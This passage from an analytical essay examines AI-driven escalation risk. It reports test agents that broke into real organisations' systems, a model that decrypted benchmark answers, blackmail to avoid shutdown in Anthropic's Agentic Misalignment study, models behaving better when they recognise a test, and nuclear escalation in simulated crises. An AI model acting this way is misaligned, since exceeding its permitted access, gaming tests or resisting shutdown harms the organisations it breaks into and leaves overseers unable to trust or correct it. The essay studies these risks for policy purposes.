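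OpenAI's email, which ministers released a few days after that article, weakens the innocent explanation. According to the email, the model made the server carry out instructions and created a small test file on it, which goes beyond opening a page. Martin also cites researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce, who found agents using real attack techniques on other public websites in May and June. Transluce linked the agents to OpenAI and said their tasks were ordinary data retrieval, unrelated to hacking.

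For anyone who runs a website, an attempt to break into the database used to be fairly good evidence of a hostile purpose, because people looking up health statistics did not do it. If AI agents on errands now do it too, such an attempt is weaker evidence than it was a year ago.

### Other intrusions that the victims missed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began after OpenAI's announcement. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six runs. The earliest incidents dated from April. The exercises involved attacking fictional targets, and the models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. One invented company shared its name with a real website, so Claude attacked the real company and reached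 a database with several hundred rows of its data. Anthropic could contact only two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had detected anything.

In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Of the five organisations in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases above, only Hugging Face has said that it caught the intruder itself. This is weak evidence that victims are much more likely to miss a stray agent than to be alarmed by one, because the AI companies found most of these cases by searching their own records, which reveals intrusions whether or not the victims noticed. A victim that noticed and blamed ordinary criminals may never have told anyone who could correct the mistake.

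### If the network had belonged to an army

If the agents had instead entered a military network in a country close to war with the United States, its defenders would have seen roughly what Hugging Face saw: thousands of rapid actions, stolen credentials, and code that looked designed to keep lasting control. They would have faced the cybersecurity dilemma, in which spying, defence and preparation for attack all begin with a break-in. If they had found the name of an OpenAI server, they might have remembered that OpenAI also supplies the Pentagon's classified networks.

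When the intrusion into Hugging Face ended on 13 July, asking Washington might not have revealed who was responsible, because OpenAI did not yet know that its models were. An American official asked that day could have checked with every military and intelligence agency and then denied involvement in good faith. A week later the United States would have had to withdraw the denial and explain that a private company's test had gone wrong, an explanation that a government that had ordered the attack might also give. In the Australian case, an honest denial could have stood for almost eight weeks.

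Defenders of a military network would also have fewer harmless precautions to choose from. Hugging Face could tear down any server it had doubts about. If a suspect server carried missile warnings, its owners might switch to backup systems and raise the alert level until they had replaced it, and the other side could see those steps as preparation for war. This would resemble the first of Acton's routes, except that the trigger would be a stray test instead of an attack on a satellite.

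Nuclear command networks seem unlikely targets, because governments generally keep their most secret networks off the public internet and the agents of 2026 went where they were likely to find answers. Unclassified military websites, contractors and utilities are more exposed. The Australian agent went to a government portal because it needed government statistics, and an agent with a question about defence spending would have a similar reason to visit a defence ministry's website.

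The events of 2026 should make future victims a little slower to assume the worst, because they now know that tests can escape. How much this helps depends on the crisis. If a ministry lowered its probability that a rival was behind an intrusion from 0.8 to 0.4, it would still be above the one-third threshold given earlier for a response with fairly serious downsides. Real attackers could also exploit the precedent by disguising an operation as an escaped test.

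### Could an AI agent start a war between two states?

Strategists have long worried about catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party deliberately draws two nuclear-armed states into a conflict. The third party is usually a smaller nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group with something to gain. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, proposes in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026) that it could be an AI agent. Panda is mainly concerned with "self-sovereign" AI, systems that can earn enough money to pay for their own computing and keep running without people.

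Such an agent would not need to touch a nuclear system or aim to start a war. Panda suggests that it might break into sensitive networks, pay a militia to start violence on a disputed border, or send false messages between governments. It might also build a reputation online as a reliable analyst of one state's missiles and then, in a crisis, publish fake evidence that the state had moved its warheads. Some of these acts could serve the agent's purposes directly. For example, if two states were about to restrict the computers it ran on, a crisis between them would distract them. In another scenario, the agent has no such plan, but a state discovers it during a crisis, cannot establish who controls it, and concludes out of fear that it belongs to the enemy.

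None of the known incidents involved an agent beyond anyone's control. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company could stop them by shutting down the work, although it took until late July to find and stop everything. Panda's more deliberate schemes need an independent agent with money and a long-term aim. The mistaken-identity version does not, because a company's agent can cause the same confusion until the company finds out. Such a crisis would be closer to inadvertent escalation than to catalytic war in the strict sense, since nobody would have meant to cause it.

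**Entry into an important system.** Agents have entered commercial production systems and, according to the Australian government, a public statistics portal. None of the incidents described here involved a military command network. The abilities that agents displayed in 2026 are more than enough to enter a sensitive but poorly defended network.

A government can misread an intrusion only if it notices it, and most of the known victims noticed nothing. The discovery would also have to happen during a crisis, and serious crises between nuclear powers are rare. But governments search their networks harder when they fear war, and can find old intrusions then. The Australian agency learned of its intruder 84 days late. A ministry that found such traces during a crisis might at first mistake them for new preparations for an attack.

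The historical evidence is strongest for the tendency to blame a rival. American officials blamed Iraq for the teenagers' break-in of 1998 and trusted the faulty radiation reading of 1973. Hugging Face blamed no state, but it was not in a military crisis with one.

A country that is hacked could respond in a way its rival sees as a threat. Past cyberattacks have seldom led to escalation, though most came in calmer times, and alerts and counter-intrusions are much more likely than missiles. Australia responded mildly when OpenAI's agent hacked it. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz on one reason, which is that Australia wants OpenAI in the country. Iran or North Korea would have no such interest.

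**Nuclear use.** Kroenig and Massa's case against a hasty launch is especially strong when the provocation is a suspicious program on a server. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that leaders may not reason so calmly. They expect current AI to amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. Their argument is a reason to give some weight to the last step, nuclear use, but it doesn't show how likely that step is.

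Suppose an agent has entered a military network during a crisis, and take some invented numbers. If the chance of detection is 0.25, the chance that the victim then blames its rival is 0.5, and the chance that it then responds in a threatening way is 0.2, the combined chance is 0.025, or one in forty. If fear raises the three figures to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, the combined chance is 0.16, or about one in six. Nuclear war would be much less likely than a threatening response. Neither result includes the chance that an agent enters such a network during a crisis.

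Panda's argument therefore explains how a crisis could get worse better than it explains how a war could start from nothing. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has distracted people from more realistic threats. That criticism largely doesn't apply to Panda, because people still make the decisions in his scenarios.

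There is no public record of a state responding to an AI test with force. Iran's drones hit data centres during a war that was already under way, and nobody has linked those strikes to a test. Australia set up a task force and considered referring the matter to the police. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

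### Does European law exempt a test that escapes?

The European Union has gone furthest towards treating the incidents as possible breaches of an AI law. Its AI Act requires developers of advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies.

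The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. A model still in testing has not been put on the market, even if it has broken into someone's server. Gori sees no consensus on how far the AI Office's powers extend in such a case.

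The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that a developer's duties run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has already applied this reading at least once, when it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape from testing, in May.

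The two readings could give different results in the Hugging Face case, because two kinds of model took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model that OpenAI already sold, run with weaker safeguards for the test. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If the exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market, it might cover the prototype but not GPT-5.6, even though Hugging Face could not have told their actions apart. The Commission's power to order a model off the European market would also achieve little against the prototype, which was never on that market.

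American legislators have drawn a similar line in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill would make large developers report certain grave events, such as a loss of control, only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the intrusion. Its wording leaves unclear whether developers would have to report an event that begins inside a structured test and ends on another company's servers.

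## When the operators or the model mistake the role

Hugging Face and Services Australia were outsiders to the systems that entered their networks, but the people who use an AI tool can also mistake its role, as American forces apparently did in the spring of 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an analyst used a chatbot to help produce an intelligence report that wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship.

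### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had some intelligence about the ship's manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst asked a chatbot about this material, and the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to help write up the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and circulated it.

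The second use was routine office work, but it may have done as much harm as the first. Officers have some reason to check an answer they read in a chat window, but when they read a standard report, they usually assume that a person has weighed the sources. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence.

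All four of CNN's sources described plans to intercept the ship. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other person said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered the use of AI and the mistake about the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but CNN's text credits officials.

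As far as the published accounts show, only the analyst knew about the chatbot until that late check. The commanders knew they were about to board a Chinese ship, but not that the case for doing so came from a chatbot. The disclosure rule that Shanahan proposed for nuclear assessments would have made both facts known to the same person. The misidentification was an ordinary error, but officers then mistook the chatbot's role when they treated the output of an unchecked query as finished intelligence.

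Nobody has explained publicly why officials took a second look. A safeguard worked, though very late, if every boarding requires such a review, but the ship escaped by luck if one officer just happened to be curious. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Its reported use of classified databases suggests a government system, unless the analyst pasted the secret material in. The distinction may not matter much for accuracy, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick" (quoted in Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

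The account rests on anonymous sources, and the many outlets that carried it repeated CNN's report without confirming it. The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not answer CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. A defence official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", which neither confirms nor denies the incident. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is impossible to say whether the chatbot invented its answer or confused one material with a similar one.

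One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have required several more steps, and an earlier case suggests that even the first was far from certain. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The case shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. However, it took place in peacetime, and China agreed to the search. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, particularly if Chinese leaders knew that the cargo was harmless. They might have found it easier to believe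 that the United States had made the false charge deliberately, as a pretext, than that a chatbot had made a mistake.

The public Chinese reaction in September was mild, and it was easier to stay calm because the boarding did not happen. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University on the danger of putting speed before verification.

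The error involving the ship may not be an isolated case. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that CNN's sources knew of similar earlier errors, and that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching them.

### What ten thousand clean tasks can prove

No one has publicly explained why the analyst trusted the chatbot. A likely reason is that it had usually been right before. Someone who has seen a tool summarise hundreds of documents without a noticeable mistake may also trust it on a question about nuclear components.

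Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much trust a clean record can justify. Suppose that a tool fails with probability p on each task, independently of the others. The chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of such a record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials with no failures, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 tasks with no failures, that upper end is about 0.0003, or three failures in ten thousand. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this rule, known as the rule of three, to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

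Even a failure rate of 0.0003 can produce many failures when a tool is in mass use. If each of the two million people who used GenAI.mil in one week had given it a single task, it would have failed 600 times at that rate. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 100,000, a tester would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If users catch only one mistake in ten, 10,000 tasks without a known failure give a bound of 0.003, ten times higher than if they caught every mistake. It is also doubtful that the tasks are independent, since ten thousand travel claims with the same layout may test a model on little more than one problem.

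The biggest assumption is that the grave cases resemble the routine ones. If one task in a thousand is grave, a record of 10,000 clean tasks includes about ten grave ones. With so few, the exact formula puts the upper bound on the failure rate for grave tasks at 0.26, so the tool could still fail in about a quarter of them. A record with no grave tasks gives no statistical bound for them. There are good reasons to expect the grave cases to differ, because they often concern secret activities, about which there is little training data, and an enemy may be trying to mislead whoever asks.

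Even if the error rate did carry over exactly, it could mislead a commander, because grave findings are rare. Imagine that one ship in 100,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapon, and that a chatbot always recognises that ship but wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of the others. Among 100,000 ships it would raise one correct alarm and about 30 false ones. Each alarm would have only about a 1 in 31 chance of being right, even though the chatbot classified 99.97 per cent of ships correctly. An analyst who knew only the 99.97 per cent figure would be far too confident in an alarm.

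### Evidence that people stop checking

A false alarm does little damage if the person who receives it checks it. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* collects recent research suggesting that many people don't check. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some problems correctly and others wrongly. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting the chatbot's answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

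Washington Technology describes these users as relying on AI even when they know it is wrong. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because nobody told the participants which answers were wrong and they did not find out, although each problem took only a minute or two to check. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback led them to overrule the chatbot more often but did not remove the effect. That gives some hope for trained analysts with a lot at stake, but an analyst in a war rarely gets immediate feedback.

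A chatbot can make people more confident in a mistaken belief, and checking with the same chatbot would make the problem worse. In a Princeton experiment reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 may guess "even numbers" when the rule is broader, and will find out only by trying a sequence that breaks the guess. An ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted what the person already believed. These participants became more confident without getting closer to the rule, while those who received unbiased examples discovered it about five times as often. An analyst who suspects that a ship is carrying nuclear parts and asks a chatbot for supporting evidence may likewise get a persuasive list even if the suspicion is wrong.

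Neither experiment involved soldiers or secret intelligence. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew very little about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people with greater knowledge. An army that gives chatbots to three million people in a few months will have many users who know only a little about AI.

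Washington Technology reports that there is little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring how these tools affect its users' judgement. A former senior military official suggested that the pace of deployment may be the reason. The article also reports that an official at Anthropic, whose models were then running in Maven, said the company had not validated the model as a reliable way to compile target lists. The model's good record at other work could not substitute for that validation.

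Experience with a tool can also make skilled people less careful. OpenAI's staff correctly traced the 27 June alert to their own hacking test, so they left the activity alone.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Since routine work reveals so little about grave cases, some researchers put models directly into imaginary ones. The largest early study was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues. They had copies of a model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now several generations old, tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The most violent was GPT-4-Base, which lacked the further training that makes a model suitable for the public.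 One of its explanations for a nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in crises over matters such as territory, resources or the survival of a government. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Over 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

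On every turn, the model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention publicly and chose an action privately, so it could bluff. The actions ranged from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents, which occasionally made an action more severe than the player had chosen. The opponent saw only the result and had to guess whether it was deliberate.

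In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for use against military forces. All-out attacks on cities were rare. No model ever gave way or surrendered, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to comply.

The result that bears most on trust is that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. In games with no fixed end, it was restrained and lost every time. When Payne set a deadline, it escalated sharply as the last turn approached and won three-quarters of its games. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have judged the model cautious, perhaps too cautious, and would have been badly wrong about how it acted under time pressure. Early in a crisis, Claude's actions usually matched its announcements, which made it look reliable, but when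 the stakes were higher it often went further than it had announced.

These results don't measure how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend a nuclear strike. The models played leaders in a game that had no real casualties and presented nuclear weapons as a normal option. No government is known to have given a model this role. A real adviser would answer narrower questions from people who could ignore it. The 21 games also involved only three models, so they are closer to three case studies than to 21 independent trials. Different instructions might have produced more peaceful games.

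Payne also didn't run the same games with human players, so his figures don't show whether the models were more warlike than people would have been. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with older models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed broadly but differed considerably on particular actions. Those differences are a problem for anyone hoping to use a model as a substitute for expert advice, since the outcome of a crisis may depend on a single action.

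Simulations can disprove a claim that a model is always cautious by showing that its restraint depends on something a tester might overlook, such as a deadline. But they can't establish that the model will be cautious in a real crisis, partly because the models may have treated the simulations as games.

### Models that recognise a test

A model needs some indication of whether its situation is real, and it can get this only from its input. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

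In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, which is the chance that it gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Because the models were asked, the study doesn't show how often they would consider the possibility unprompted.

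Some models say without being prompted that they may be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document it published with the model in 2025, reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. In early 2026 the testing organisation Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found no serious misbehaviour. But the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought the results gave little evidence about its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matched its developer's intentions.

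The same model went further in a test of web research. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how, on only two of 1,266 questions, the model's long searches failed and it began to consider whether the question came from a benchmark. It identified the benchmark, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. Nobody had told it that it was taking a test, or which one. Bengio and colleagues likewise found in the international safety report that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

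**Good behaviour only under test** is the mistake that worries safety researchers most, because it makes the test results they rely on less trustworthy. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic team gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, from which it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The team told the model to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it reasoned that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those where it reasoned that this was a test.

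That comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, since something else about those runs might have influenced both. Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues found stronger evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project of Apollo and OpenAI. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but the trained model also mentioned tests more often. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited its written reasoning to remove the recognition that it was being tested, and rarer when they added it. So part of the improvement may have come from the model becoming better at spotting tests.

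This weakens the rule of three further. Suppose that a model passes 10,000 safety tests and recognises 8,000 of them as tests. Only the other 2,000 show what it does when it sees no sign of a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in that condition is 3/2,000, or 0.0015, five times the 0.0003 that the full record seems to support. The tester also has to know which 2,000 tests the model didn't recognise, and a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

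**Treating a real situation as a test** has had less study but has already done damage. Claude, wrongly told that it was offline, reached three real organisations during Anthropic's exercises. Attackers can also deliberately mislead a model to get its help. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers, whom the company linked to the Chinese state, told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. They used it against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. The commercial safeguards that turned away Hugging Face's investigators had the opposite fault, because they blocked defenders as if they were attackers.

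A model can also dismiss real events because they don't fit its training data. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Gemini 3, with web search off, that the year was 2025. The model kept replying that it was still 2024 and that Karpathy had fabricated his evidence. The mistake was harmless and disappeared once the model could search. But a war that began after a model's training ended would look just as unfamiliar, and a model on an isolated military network might have no independent source to check.

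Even a fairly accurate detector of tests would often be wrong in normal use, because most requests are real. Suppose a model correctly labels 80 per cent of tests but also labels 30 per cent of real requests as tests, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.83 allows. If 100 of its next 10,000 requests are tests, it will correctly label 80 of them and mislabel 2,970 real requests. Fewer than 3 per cent of the requests it labels as tests will actually be tests. A stricter threshold would reduce these mistakes, but the model would also miss more tests.

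Staff at a military headquarters rehearse wars far more often than they fight them, and they write their exercises to look real. A model that labelled every report of incoming missiles an exercise might be right for years and build an error-free record long enough to satisfy the rule of three. People have made the opposite error, mistaking an exercise for an attack. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on the live screens of the North American air defence command as a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off before officers checked the radars and satellites directly and established that no missiles were coming. A model can make that check only if someone has connected it to the radars and satellites.

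## Keeping the roles apart by rules and by design

The false alarm of November 1979 ended harmlessly partly because people decided whether to launch missiles and could check the radars themselves. Several governments have since promised to keep people in that position, but their promises protect the decision to launch much better than they protect the information behind it.

### What governments have promised

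The Biden administration made the first of these promises in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States would keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, Chris McGuire recalls suggesting something similar at the White House in mid-2021. Defence officials found the idea odd because they couldn't see why anyone would hand that decision to a machine. McGuire thinks the sentence got into the review almost because those officials had bigger worries. Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later in 2022.

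On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, the other former official, wouldn't call this an agreement, since the two governments only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. Congress then added section 1638 to the defence act for 2025. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes its main provision, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision.

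UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), makes a broader demand, for human control and oversight of nuclear command (NC3) systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies to that effect. The Assembly can't compel them, and all the nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American complaint about "centralized control over a critical technology", but it concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general. The United States may have been objecting to UN oversight of AI more than to human control of nuclear weapons. The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal on 4 December 2026, at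 a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

Section 1638 is the most secure of these commitments because it remains law until Congress changes it, though it declares a policy and does not forbid anything outright. A new administration can replace a posture review without asking Congress, and it is unclear how far the present administration feels bound by Biden's review. In June 2026, AI Frontiers listed the legal barriers to an AI launch decision and cited the statute and the Biden–Xi statement, but not the review. The Biden–Xi statement has no expiry date and no means of enforcement.

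A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would set a firmer rule by prohibiting the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Congress could pass such a rule as part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the 2027 version had passed the full House but only a committee in the Senate (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

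| Commitment | What it reserves for people | Does it reach warning and intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A part in every action critical to informing or executing the decision | Yes, but AI may do most of the work |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Positive action in carrying out the decision | Only where AI would compromise a safeguard |
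| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Control and oversight of NC3 systems | Yes, within NC3 |

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

According to the Arms Control Association, the phrase has historically meant that people check and analyse the output of nuclear command systems, deal with technical problems, and decide whether to launch. In political statements, it often means only that a person makes the final decision.

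Even the broader meaning leaves room for AI. McGuire complains that people garble the American commitment into "no AI in NC3". He calls this "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be a great help in detecting attacks. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop section 1638, also reads it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications, in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found that the five recognised nuclear powers all see value in AI for early warning, awareness of events and decision support. All five also accept the idea of a human in the loop, but she could not establish that they mean the same thing by it.

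Suppose one model sorts satellite readings and reports a probable attack, a second ranks the possible responses, and an officer shows the president the top three. Because the president chooses, the government has kept its promise, even if both models were wrong. A single human decision can also authorize many later decisions by machines. Vaddi imagines a president approving a plan to destroy China's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then striking their targets without separate approvals. No American nuclear weapon works this way now.

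People were in the loop throughout the near-boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026, so a rule requiring human decisions would have changed nothing.

### Stronger rules for nuclear command

Saltini, then at the European Leadership Network think tank, proposed that the nuclear powers agree to a moratorium on putting high-risk models into NC3. Her report draws on confidential discussions among experts from the five countries. The risk rating would depend on both the model and its job, so a model that picks the best path for a message would score lower than one that helps with strategic decisions.

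She singled out large language models because they can state falsehoods confidently, engineers struggle to trace how they reach an answer, and attackers can tamper with them. Developers would also have to train them on simulated nuclear crises, because there are few real ones to learn from. Models have become far more capable since 2023, which weakens the concern about confident falsehoods more than the others. The proposal's larger weakness is that it covers only NC3, so a chatbot in an intelligence office would remain outside the moratorium even if its answer reached a president an hour later.

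The Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to separate the systems that warn of attack from those that authorise the use of nuclear weapons, with a person carrying information between them. It calls this arrangement a firebreak. If a warning model reported forty missiles, nothing would change in the authorisation system until an officer had read the report and entered it there. The association worries, for instance, that a warning model trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, and so mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

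The officer has to check the model's report as well as copy it. Participants in the "cognitive surrender" experiments could have checked the chatbot's answers, but an officer who has only the model's report can't check it. Participants in Saltini's crisis exercises asked for separate warning systems that don't rely on the same AI data sources. The transfer also takes time. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes, and says hypersonic weapons can cut it to less than ten. A two-minute transfer would take up a tenth of a 20-minute window but a quarter of an eight-minute one.

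Within about a year of proposing the moratorium, Saltini argued against relying on such prohibitions. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) write that excluding certain types of AI and promising human control both create a false sense of security, because neither guarantees a low chance of an accident. They propose that governments agree on a maximum chance of accidental nuclear launch, for example 1 in 10,000,000 a year, and that each country decide how to stay below it.

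The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate such small risks with event trees, which follow an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan sketch a tree that begins with an AI system inventing threat data. With some made-up numbers, suppose this happens once in ten years, backup systems miss the error one time in 100, human checkers then miss it one time in 100, and leaders act on it one time in 1,000. The risk is

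0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00000001 a year,

or one in 100 million, which is well under the ceiling. But the second check is only this good if it is independent of the first. If the human checkers consult the same model as the backup systems, they might miss half of the errors that get past those systems. The risk would then be fifty times higher, and five times over the ceiling.

No government could confirm such a figure by experience, because by the rule of three it would need 30 million years without an accidental launch. The roughly eighty years since 1945 can only support an upper bound of about 4 per cent a year. The figure would therefore have to come from multiplying estimates. The least certain of these concern people and organisations, which Saltini and Pan acknowledge the method handles poorly. They think the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would show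 that promises of human control are not enough. A ceiling on accidents would also not cover many of the cases that worried Acton, in which leaders escalate deliberately after misreading the other side.

### The case for more AI, and for worrying about something else

A moratorium could also keep out systems that would prevent mistakes. Vaddi argues that faster detection could give a president more time to make a prudent decision. Saltini's own list of possible benefits includes fewer errors from fatigue and better identification of different kinds of attack. In the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident, for example, a model with access to the foreign ministry's announcement could have matched it to the radar track and shown the crew what they were probably looking at, although a properly forwarded message would have done so too.

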